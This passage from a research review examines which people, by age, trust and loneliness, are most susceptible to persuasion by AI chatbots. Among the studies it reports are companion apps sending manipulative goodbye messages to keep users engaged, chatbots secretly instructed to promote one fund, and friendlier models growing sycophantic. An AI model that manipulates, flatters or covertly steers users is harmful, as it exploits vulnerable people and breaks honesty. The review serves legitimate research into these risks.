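The odds of persuasion were 42% lower in the LLMimic group (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of the control group had been persuaded, this would mean 37% of the LLMimic group was. The tutorial also raised scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy (knowledge of AI and ability to use it). But people with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded, so the higher scores did not explain the tutorial's effect.

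Trust does not explain the tutorial's effect either, because average trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups and people's trust did not predict their decisions. The tutorial may have taught a skill that neither questionnaire measured, such as noticing when a chatbot is avoiding a question. When people in the LLMimic group refused the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, they mentioned its behaviour more often than control participants did.

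The American result is only weak evidence against a role for trust. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of persuasion by an estimated 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.39). If two people were three points apart, the more trusting one's odds could be anywhere from about a quarter lower to 2.7 times as high. The experiment also had no control group that made the same choices without a persuasive chatbot. A trusting person might have donated anyway, or chosen the same hotel for its location.

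The Italian result has a different weakness. Participants rated their trust before every conversation, so their ratings in the second week could reflect what had happened in the first. Someone who felt that an LLM had improved her thinking might trust it more afterward. Trust would then predict later reports of change partly because earlier conversations had raised it.

The studies also measured different things. Trust could make people more willing to accept an LLM's facts about a candidate without making them more willing to hand over money. That would reconcile the results, but nobody has tested it by measuring trust the same way across several kinds of request.

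Trust does not easily explain the age difference in Poland, because that analysis controlled for trust in AI and everyday AI use. Fan and colleagues recruited adults from 18 to over 65 but did not include age in their regression. Even if they had, their sample would have been too small to compare age groups usefully, since the tutorial's overall effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

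### Arguing back against an AI

How people behave during a conversation may affect persuasion as much as their traits do. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

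People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said AI was hard to persuade because it had no real opinions or because its position was fixed. Arguing with an AI may therefore seem pointless, and people who stop arguing also stop producing reasons for their own view.

On some subjects, it may not matter whether people believe they are talking to an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Claims about a conspiracy depend more on evidence than a preference for morning exercise does, so on such topics the facts in the reply may matter more than what people assume about its author.

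Tomaino does not mention an age difference, but older people could argue with a chatbot more or less than younger people do. An 80-year-old who has rarely used one may argue with it as she would with a person, or she may assume that a computer cannot be wrong and say nothing.

Earlier experiments provide little evidence about the role of arguing back, because they changed how much people could argue. Participants in Kobe read a prepared text and could not reply. In Italy, the screen offered openings such as "What you wrote is incorrect because…" during the first three rounds, which may have encouraged quiet participants to object and so reduced differences that would appear in ordinary use. An experiment could test the role of arguing back by giving such openings to a random half of each age group and measuring how much they reduced persuasion.

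### Country differences in the Google DeepMind study

Where people live could also matter more than their age. Akbulut and colleagues ran their investment experiment, and similar ones on public policy and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often than the others. But they were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The countries would therefore rank differently on susceptibility depending on whether it was measured by changes in belief or by actions.

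These comparisons combine the people who used the chatbot with the control groups, who read one-sided cards, so they do not show that the chatbot's effects differed by country. The policies and investment funds also differed between India and the other countries, which may explain some of the gaps.

Akbulut and colleagues did not test age. Half of their 24 main tests compared the chatbot and card groups, and the other half compared countries. The researchers asked about attitudes to AI and, in the investment experiment, financial literacy, but only after the conversation, so persuasion could already have changed some of the answers.

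In the investment data, 64% of people who first preferred the other fund switched to the promoted one after talking to the chatbot, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The sample is large enough that comparing its younger and older halves would have about an 80% chance of detecting an age difference of 15 percentage points, roughly half of the overall effect. Akbulut and colleagues plan to release their data, so other researchers could run this comparison if the release includes ages.

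The chatbot's advantage over the cards was much smaller for policy than for investments. For health, one version of the chatbot strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. If the same model's effect varies this much by subject, a person's susceptibility may too.

### Whether any trait identifies susceptible people

The table compares the traits that these studies measured.

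| Trait | Predicted more persuasion | Did not clearly predict persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Carrillo and colleagues (self-reported change); Lin and colleagues, Canada (exploratory) | Fan and colleagues (payments and hotel choices) |
| Extraversion | Carrillo and colleagues (self-reported change) | Eder and colleagues (measured change) |
| Agreeableness | Carrillo and colleagues (self-reported change) | None |
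| Need for cognition | Carrillo and colleagues (self-reported change) | None |
| AI literacy | None | Fan and colleagues (payments and hotel choices) |

Trust in AI is the best candidate, because it predicted persuasion in two countries and the American result does not rule out a moderate relationship. The evidence for agreeableness and need for cognition comes from a single study and relies on self-reports. Extraversion did not predict persuasion in the only study here that compared it with measured changes of opinion.

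Even with all its predictors, the Italian model would be a poor way to pick out individuals. If it were used to flag the fifth of people with the highest predicted opinion change, and the scores followed bell curves, about 48% of those flagged would truly be in the top fifth for reported change, compared with 20% if people were chosen at random. The model would also miss more than half of the people in that top fifth. With an R² of 0.17, the share correctly flagged would fall to about 39%. Predicting who will actually change their mind, or hand over money, could well be harder.

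## Children and adolescents

Nearly all experiments on persuasion by chatbots have recruited adults, so the evidence about younger people comes from related studies of which sources children trust, whether they go along with a group, and what they remember after being misled. On several of these measures people become harder to influence as they grow up, but not steadily. Resistance to friends changes little between 10 and 14, rises until 18 and then levels off. Children turn to machines for facts more often at 8 than at 4, and in some memory experiments they accept more false suggestions at 11 than at 5.

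### Recognising persuasion and judging sources

People can resist a persuasive message more easily if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In 1994 the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright called what people know about such attempts "persuasion knowledge", and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) lists it among the theories relevant to LLM persuasion. Some of the social understanding behind it appears early. According to *The Development of Adolescent Social Cognition*, children tease and lie by about two and a half, and at 5 or 6 they tell white lies to protect other people's feelings. But a child who can lie to avoid punishment may still not realise that a friendly character in an advert wants her to ask for a toy. Even a 16-year-old may get no warning that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, because its instructions to favour one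 fund, for example, can be hidden.

Children also learn to choose between sources, which psychologists call selective trust. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* distinguishes quickly forming a general preference for someone from more carefully considering what that person knows. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which 3-year-olds preferred to learn from a robot that had been accurate. By 4, children preferred real explanations to circular ones, which only restate the question. Children learn to match the source to the question later. In *The Minds That Matter*, they began at about seven and a half to favour a robot credited with thinking over one credited with feelings, but only on factual questions.

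Haber and colleagues found that a machine's reputation can matter more to young children than the quality of its answer. In their first experiment, 143 children aged 4 to 6 chose whether to ask a voice assistant, such as Alexa, or "a child like you" questions such as how fish breathe underwater. The experimenter read a scripted answer from each. Half of the children heard a real explanation from the assistant and a circular one from the other child, and the rest heard the reverse. On the first question, significantly more children endorsed the assistant's answer, and the quality of the explanation made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, another 167 children also preferred the assistant to a teacher.

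Age made no detectable difference in the first experiment, but the children's ages spanned only three years. Over a wider range, reliance on machines seems to grow with age rather than decline. Haber and colleagues cite one study in which children of 7 and 8 were more likely than those of 4 and 5 to take factual questions to a voice assistant instead of a person. In another, which covered ages 4 to 8, older children were more likely to endorse information from Google over a teacher's. That preference may be sensible, since a search engine is often the better source on subjects such as fish.

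*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) found that children who already knew something about a topic could better tell whether a chatbot was right. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) reviews research in which children trusted AI too much on unfamiliar subjects. In one case, they accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. Schooling should therefore make children more resistant as they get older, but only on subjects they have learned about, which even at 16 may not include investment fund charges.

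### Teenagers' trust in chatbots

The way a chatbot talks also affects how much young people trust it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot replied like a friend ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The other gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

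On a scale from 1 to 5, the adolescents gave the friendly chatbot an average of 3.95 for trust and the neutral one 3.64. Their average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, so they may have trusted the friendly chatbot partly because they thought its advice was better. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, but that difference was larger than the one in trust.

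Older adolescents trusted the friendly chatbot less than younger ones did. The correlation was weak (−0.15), but it corresponds to a fall of about half a point between ages 11 and 15. Trust in the neutral chatbot was not significantly related to age. These results give some support to the idea that vulnerability declines during the early teens, at least to chatbots that act like friends. However, the participants read someone else's conversation instead of having their own, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether either chatbot changed anyone's opinion.

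Of the parents, 53% preferred the friendly chatbot, compared with 67% of the adolescents. The parents were choosing for their child, so this difference doesn't show that adults find the friendly chatbot less appealing themselves. The adolescents who preferred it had worse family relationships and more anxiety, on average, than those who preferred the neutral one.

Teenagers' stated trust in AI may not match their behavior. In *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, a survey of school students, trust in AI's answers was low, yet most students did not regularly check them. Comparisons between age groups conflict. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study in which people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did. It also cites several studies in which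 younger adults trusted automated systems, including a customer-service chatbot, less than older adults did.

### Resisting peers

The belief that teenagers are impressionable owes much to research on peer pressure. Researchers used to ask teenagers what they would do if their friends wanted to steal or cheat, and found that conformity peaked at about 14. Steinberg and Monahan (2007) objected in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* that such answers may only show how common misbehaviour is at each age.

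They instead gave 3,676 Americans aged 10 to 30 ten pairs of statements that sound about equally respectable. In one pair, the first statement describes people who go along with their friends to keep them happy, and the second describes people who refuse even though it makes their friends unhappy. Scores run from 1 to 4, and higher scores mean more resistance. Many of the participants aged 14 to 18 were serious young offenders, so the last column of the table gives scores for a community sample alone.

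| Age | Average score, everyone | Average score, community sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 2.84 | 3.01 |
| 12 | 2.95 | 3.14 |
| 14 | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| 16 | 3.02 | 3.16 |
| 18 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 3.32 | 3.43 |
| 23–30 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

After adjustment for sex, ethnicity, social class, IQ and sample, average resistance did not differ significantly between any two ages from 10 to 14, or between any two ages from 18 upwards. Between 14 and 18 it rose by about 0.3 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Steinberg and Monahan also interviewed the young offenders every six months for three years. Their resistance rose with age and levelled off at around 20, so the pattern is not just a cohort effect.

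This evidence relies on people's descriptions of themselves, and a 20-year-old may simply be more eager than a 14-year-old to seem independent. *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* found no difference between adolescents and adults on the same questionnaire, though in a small, all-female sample. Behaviour did differ by age in a 2005 laboratory experiment that Steinberg and Monahan cite. The presence of peers doubled risk-taking among teenagers in mid-adolescence, raised it by half among undergraduates, and had no effect on adults.

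Other experiments come closer to measuring persuasion. In *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, participants rated how likely they were to do helpful or antisocial things, saw ratings that supposedly came from other adolescents, and then rated themselves again. For both kinds of behaviour, 18-year-olds moved less towards the others' ratings than 11-year-olds did. This supports a decline in susceptibility with age, perhaps even at the ages where the questionnaire shows none.

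The age pattern also depends on who is doing the influencing. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, children and young adults changed their risk ratings more after seeing adults' ratings than after seeing teenagers' ratings. Young adolescents were not influenced more by adults. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* reviews conflicting results on popular classmates. One study found that their influence was the same from ages 11 to 18, while others found that it emerged only in mid-adolescence. A chatbot that writes like a classmate might therefore be most persuasive at different ages than one that writes like a teacher.

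### Children, adults and a group of robots

Machines can exert social pressure on children. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a task that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Each participant hears the rest of the group say which of three lines is as long as a fourth, then answers aloud. In 12 of the 18 rounds, everyone else gives the same wrong answer. The right answer is easy to see, so someone who repeats the wrong one is probably trying to fit in. In Asch's original experiments, people went along with the group in 32% of the rounds where it was wrong.

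Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three humanoid robots, each 58 cm tall. They randomly assigned 43 children aged 7 to 9 to do the task alone or with the robots. They assigned 60 adults aged 18 to 69 to do it alone, with the robots or with three people who were in on the experiment.

When the group was wrong, adults made significantly more errors with other people than alone, but not with the robots. Children made significantly more errors with the robots than alone, and 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer. Random errors would match about half the time, since each round had only two wrong lines. When the robots answered correctly, the children were about as accurate as those who worked alone, so the robots were not merely distracting them.

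The contrast between children and adults is less certain than it looks, because the two groups had different instructions. The adults read that the research concerned visual discrimination "in humans and robots", which gave them a reason to wonder how well the robots could see. The children heard that they were taking an eye test. Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) adds that small robots may have seemed more like equals to the children. An earlier study with four robots of the same type also found that adults resisted. Neither study included anyone aged 10 to 17, so the decline could come at any point in that range.

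Conforming also differs from being persuaded, since a child may name the wrong line aloud while knowing it is wrong. Asch found that people conform less when they write their answers privately. Someone typing to a chatbot usually faces one machine without an audience, so the pressure that Vollmer and colleagues created may be largely absent.

### When false memories increase with age

Young children usually accept more false suggestions about what they have seen than older children and adults do. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in most of 29 earlier articles. Its four experiments showed that the pattern can reverse when the false detail fits the theme of the event.

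Participants watched a film of a robbery that included things people associate with a gun, such as black clothing, but no gun. They then either heard a supposed eyewitness mention a gun or answered questions that assumed there was one, such as what colour it was. Later they said which items they had seen. The table shows how often they claimed to have seen suggested items that were central to the robbery, such as the gun. The age bands varied slightly between experiments.

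| Experiment | Ages 4–6 | Ages 6–9 | Ages 10–12 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | 12% | 46% | 48% |
| 2 | 30% | 62% | 57% | Not tested |
| 3 | Not tested | 80% | Not tested | 57% |
| 4 | 66% | 88% | 73% | Not tested |

Most of the increase came before the age of 12. Otgaar and colleagues relied mainly on scores that correct for response bias. The correction matters because the youngest children in the fourth experiment falsely remembered 23% of unrelated items that nobody had shown or mentioned, compared with 4% among the older children. On the corrected scores, the adults in the third experiment were no less prone to false memories than the 7- and 8-year-olds, and were more prone to them for incidental details, such as brochures in the bank.

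This is probably because older children know more about robberies. They quickly connect a balaclava and black clothes with a gun, so the suggestion feels familiar, while 5-year-olds make fewer of these connections. The reversal therefore depends on an event with many related details and a false suggestion that fits them. Teenagers' greater knowledge helps them reject implausible claims, but it may also make them more likely to accept plausible ones.

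It is less clear how much of the increase comes from suggestion. Only the first experiment included people who had heard no false account of the robbery, and many of them still reported the central items: 42% at ages 6 and 7, 37% at 11 and 12, and 33% among adults. Compared with these rates, suggestion raised reporting by 9 percentage points among the older children and 15 among the adults, but lowered it by 30 among the youngest. It is hard to see why a false account would make young children so much less likely to report these items, and with only about a dozen of them in each condition, the result may be due to chance.

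### Obstacles to testing minors directly

No published experiment appears to have measured how much talking with a current LLM changes minors' opinions relative to a control group. Trust, conformity and memory are relevant to persuasion, but measuring them doesn't show how much a chatbot would change a 12-year-old's opinion.

The need for consent is one obstacle to studying children. Vollmer and colleagues needed permission from both the school and the parents, and Otgaar and colleagues ended up with unequal age groups because they could test only children whose parents agreed. Parents who allow a study of AI persuasion may be unusually relaxed about technology, so their children may not be typical. Requiring consent also makes it hard to recruit the large samples that age comparisons need.

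Deception is another problem. People behave less naturally if they know that a study is about persuasion, so researchers often explain its purpose only afterwards. Vollmer and colleagues told the children at the end that the robots had been trying to "trick" them. That explanation is easy to understand when the subject is the length of a line, but it may work less well after a chatbot has spent ten minutes changing a child's view of a political issue, especially if some of its claims were false. This risk is harder to control with a live LLM because nobody can check its replies in advance.

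Researchers have worked around these obstacles by studying chatbots' answers or parents' use of chatbots instead. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* examined chatbots' answers to researchers posing as teenagers with questions about eating and body weight, but did not test how teenagers respond to such answers. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a Chinese trial in which parents of girls aged 12 to 15 used a chatbot. After two weeks, 7.1% of the girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine or had an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. A chatbot can thus affect what happens to children by influencing their parents.

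A direct test could start with a harmless question, such as whether schools should have uniforms, and use arguments that adults had checked beforehand. Giving the same arguments to people aged 10 to 80 would show whether susceptibility falls through the teens and at what age it stops falling. This research also has an ethical justification. About 60% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have already used a conversational chatbot, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*. Excluding minors from experiments doesn't prevent that exposure, and it leaves the people who write age limits and other rules for minors without direct evidence.

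## Loneliness, attachment and dependence on chatbots

Most experiments on AI persuasion last a few minutes, but some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months and come to see it as a friend. One worry is that lonely people will grow attached to a chatbot and then do what it suggests. Experiments show that making a chatbot friendly can increase users' attachment to it, but hardly anyone has tested whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

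### From loneliness to influence

Suppose the 80-year-old with the risky fund starts talking to a chatbot because she has nobody else. She tells it about her late husband and her worries about money. It always replies kindly, so she grows attached to it and trusts it. When it recommends the fund, she follows its advice more readily than she would a stranger's. If she also finds it hard to talk to it less, she has become emotionally dependent on it.

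Most evidence for the early steps comes from users' own accounts. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people tell chatbots more because they don't expect a chatbot to be annoyed or to judge them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants described becoming attached after sharing personal problems and receiving support, and some came to depend on the chatbot for advice. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews studies of the companion app Replika in which distressed and isolated users formed attachments, and their trust and disclosure increased over time. These accounts show that the steps can happen in this order, but not how often loneliness leads to attachment.

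Even if every step is real, loneliness may have little effect on persuasion for the average person. Suppose that being one standard deviation higher on loneliness raises disclosure by 0.4 standard deviations, and that disclosure affects attachment, attachment affects trust, and trust affects influence equally strongly. If loneliness has no other effect on persuasion, the total is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

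That is too small for almost any experiment to detect. The effect could still be large for a minority of people in whom each step is strong.

### Loneliness at different ages

Loneliness is the feeling of having too little social connection, while social isolation is an actual lack of contact, as *Estimating the prevalence of social and emotional loneliness across the adult lifespan* explains. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* reports that studies have classed 17% to 47% of Singaporeans aged 60 and over as isolated but only about 8% as lonely.

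Many studies find that loneliness is higher in youth and old age than in midlife. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* describes an analysis of nine longitudinal studies with 128,118 people aged 13 to 103. Loneliness peaked around age 30, was lowest between 40 and 50, and peaked again after 80.

Other studies have found different patterns of loneliness across age. *Associations of subjective age trajectories with loneliness and stress across adulthood* cites a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies in which average loneliness stayed stable through adulthood. *Trajectories of loneliness in later life* cites international evidence that loneliness is generally more common among older adults in most countries. The review *Risk factors for loneliness* found some studies in which loneliness followed a U shape with age, some in which it fell steadily and some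 in which it rose steadily. It attributes the conflicting results partly to the countries studied, how researchers measure loneliness, and differences between men and women.

*Advancing the Study of Loneliness and Health in Older Adults* (Ong, Graham and colleagues, 2021) found a U-shaped relationship between age and loneliness in three large panels from England, continental Europe and the United States. These panels mainly recruit people aged 50 and over, so they are good evidence that loneliness rises in old age but weak evidence that it falls from youth to midlife.

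Another reason is that some researchers hold other causes of loneliness constant. *Risk factors for loneliness* notes that the link between age and loneliness is often very weak and can disappear after these adjustments. If 80-year-olds are lonelier because more of them are widowed, comparing only widowed people of different ages will hide the difference.

Age patterns in loneliness can also change over time. *Increasing loneliness in Japan, 1983–2023* found that loneliness rose among adolescents over those 40 years, with no significant trend among adults or older people. However, the correlation between loneliness and survey year was almost the same for older people (0.22) as for adolescents (0.24). The adolescent result was significant mainly because it drew on 104 datasets, compared with 21 for older people.

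### Who uses chatbots for company

Lonely people are only at risk in this way if they use chatbots, and younger people are more likely to use them for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the population by age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of these users, 68% had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used companion apps.

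The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, after adjustment for general AI use and other characteristics. Over 50 years, the odds would fall to about 36% of their starting level (0.98⁵⁰). If half of 25-year-olds used AI in this way, about 27% of otherwise similar 75-year-olds would too. The estimate assumes a steady decline, so it could miss a rise among the very old.

Use may be even more common among teenagers. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. Neuroscience News reports that only 60% have used any conversational chatbot, so the surveys must have defined use differently. The British and American figures also come from different questions, and neither source gives a comparable figure for people over 80.

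### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on emotional dependence is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which differed in mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

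By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or other outside factors could have caused both changes.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than participants who had started at the same level but used it less. But participants chose how long to talk to it. A marriage breaking down, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

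Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those in the voice groups became less dependent than those in the text group. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones. These comparisons are less reliable than random assignment would normally make them, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, with averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice.

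Older participants ended the trial slightly more dependent than younger ones who had started at the same level (β = 0.02, p < 0.01). Age did not significantly predict loneliness. The dependence result contradicts the idea that vulnerability falls steadily with age, but it is weak evidence. It came from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics. The average participant was 40, with a standard deviation of 12 years, so only about 15 of the 981 participants would be over 65 if ages followed a bell curve. The analysis also fitted a straight line, so it cannot show whether dependence is lowest in midlife.

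Few people in the trial became very dependent. Dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 when Fang and colleagues first measured it, after a week of use. The trial therefore provides more evidence about mild attachment than about the severe dependence that worries parents and doctors.

### Friendlier chatbots

Kirk and colleagues tested more directly whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made five versions of a Llama model, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. Participants talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal problems or British politics.

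The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of a friendlier chatbot |
|---|---|
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on it for problems and advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |

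Participants grew most attached to a moderately friendly version of the chatbot and liked the friendliest one less. They rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of developing dependence. This does not mean that 23% became dependent, because the classification depends only on whether each person's two trends went up or down, and random changes in ratings could put many people in this group. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a friendlier version of the chatbot instead of a colder one. Among people who discussed personal problems with a friendlier version, about one more in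 every 11 showed it than among people who discussed politics with a colder version.

In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance, while in the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues found that they reduced dependence. The trials used different comparison groups, and the one in the MIT trial could choose its own topics, which may have included personal ones. The outcomes also differed, since reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, while dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

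The British results are averages across adults of all ages. Kirk and colleagues found that adjusting for age did not change them, but this does not show whether a friendly chatbot has the same effect on a 25-year-old as on a 75-year-old.

### Benefits and longer-term effects

In the British trial, the friendlier versions of the chatbot increased attachment and lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation. After a month, however, they had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social connection.

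A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), found worse outcomes. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. The analysis corrected for dropout. However, the study did not assign anyone to use the app, so people may have turned to it because their social lives were already shrinking.

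Other studies are more favourable. In a 2026 survey described in *The User-In-Context Framework*, people who were more attached to a chatbot reported higher wellbeing but a less clear sense of who they were. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely than other users but have more problems controlling their use.

Regular chatbot use does not necessarily become a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the AI companion.

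### Older adults and human-like chatbots

A study at the Singapore University of Technology and Design suggests that lonely older people do not find a chatbot most appealing when it resembles a person. The researchers invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with a cartoon avatar, and then asked whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life.

Asia Research News reports that people were more willing to use the chatbot Ami Chat if they felt confident operating it, it seemed genuine, and the conversation felt close. People who rated their own health less positively were also more willing. Once the researchers accounted for closeness, those who found the chatbot more human-like were less willing to use it. *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of Ami Chat with only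 32 participants, also linked the quality of the social interaction to willingness to use it.

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) doesn't mention the adjustment for closeness, which changes what the result means. Suppose each extra point of closeness raises willingness to use a chatbot by 0.6 points, and each extra point of human-likeness lowers it by 0.2. If people who rate the chatbot one point more human-like also feel half a point closer to it, they will be 0.1 points more willing overall (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2). Older people could therefore be slightly more willing to use human-like chatbots, even though human-likeness puts them off when closeness is equal.

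The study also recorded first impressions after one session and included nobody under 60. Older people may not be the only ones who dislike chatbots that seem too human, since British adults of all ages also liked the friendliest version of Llama less than the moderately friendly one.

How close people feel to a chatbot may depend more on whether they know it is a machine than on how human it seems. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 participants. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when they believed the AI was human. An older person who forgets, or never understood, that a companion chatbot is a machine could become closer to it than studies of informed users suggest.

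### Messages that discourage goodbyes

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with messages meant to make the user feel guilty or curious enough to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to play users saying goodbye on six popular apps, 200 times on each. On five of the apps, 37% of replies overall used manipulative tactics to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used them.

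De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds when the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 42 seconds when it said it existed only for them and needed them.

Curiosity and anger explained much of this extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Guilt might matter more in longer relationships. One user in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

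This experiment mainly compared messages, not age groups. If the people who received the "one more thing" message or the ordinary farewell were split into younger and older halves, there would be an 80% chance of detecting an age difference if the message's effect differed by about 46 seconds between the halves, which is more than half its average effect. Smaller differences would be easy to miss. The experiment also excluded minors, although teenagers may be the heaviest users of companion apps.

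Most of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their owners have a reason to keep users talking. But staying an extra minute is minor compared with buying a risky fund, and it does not show that a user would follow the chatbot's advice on other matters.

### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

In the closest test, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 adults made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about nutrition or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A correction later came from Drew itself, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. On average, it worked equally well from all three sources.

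People who felt a stronger connection with the chatbot Drew changed their belief more when it made the correction. There was no such link when the correction came from another source. This suggests that a bond with a chatbot makes a person easier for that chatbot to persuade, rather than easier to persuade in general.

The evidence is limited, though. Sen and Lee did not randomly assign people to feel close to Drew, and those who enjoyed the conversation may have paid more attention to it. With only 40 people in each group, chance could also explain why the link appeared in only one of them. A 15-minute chat creates little dependence, and the average participant was 31. The change was also towards the truth, so the same bond could help a chatbot correct false beliefs as well as spread them.

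A friendly manner alone does not reliably increase persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city. An AI assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made it less persuasive, unless it also related its explanations to the person's job, studies or hobbies. Even then, it did no better than the plain version. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but the friendly style did not work by increasing trust. However, the study is weak evidence about the effects of months of companionship, because the chatbot was new to the participants.

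The British trial comes closest to testing whether attachment leads to persuasion, because friendlier chatbots increased a measure of reliance that included acting on their advice. But this measure was self-reported and also included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable donations, and planned to publish those results separately. Those results could show whether the versions that created more attachment were also more persuasive.

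An attached user may also become more fixed in their existing views. When Kirk and colleagues increased the model's friendliness from the lowest setting they tested to the highest, its score on a test of telling users what they want to hear rose from 37% to 89%. A companion like this could encourage the 80-year-old to buy a fund she already likes, even if it might not talk her into one she distrusts.

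### Cases at both ends of life

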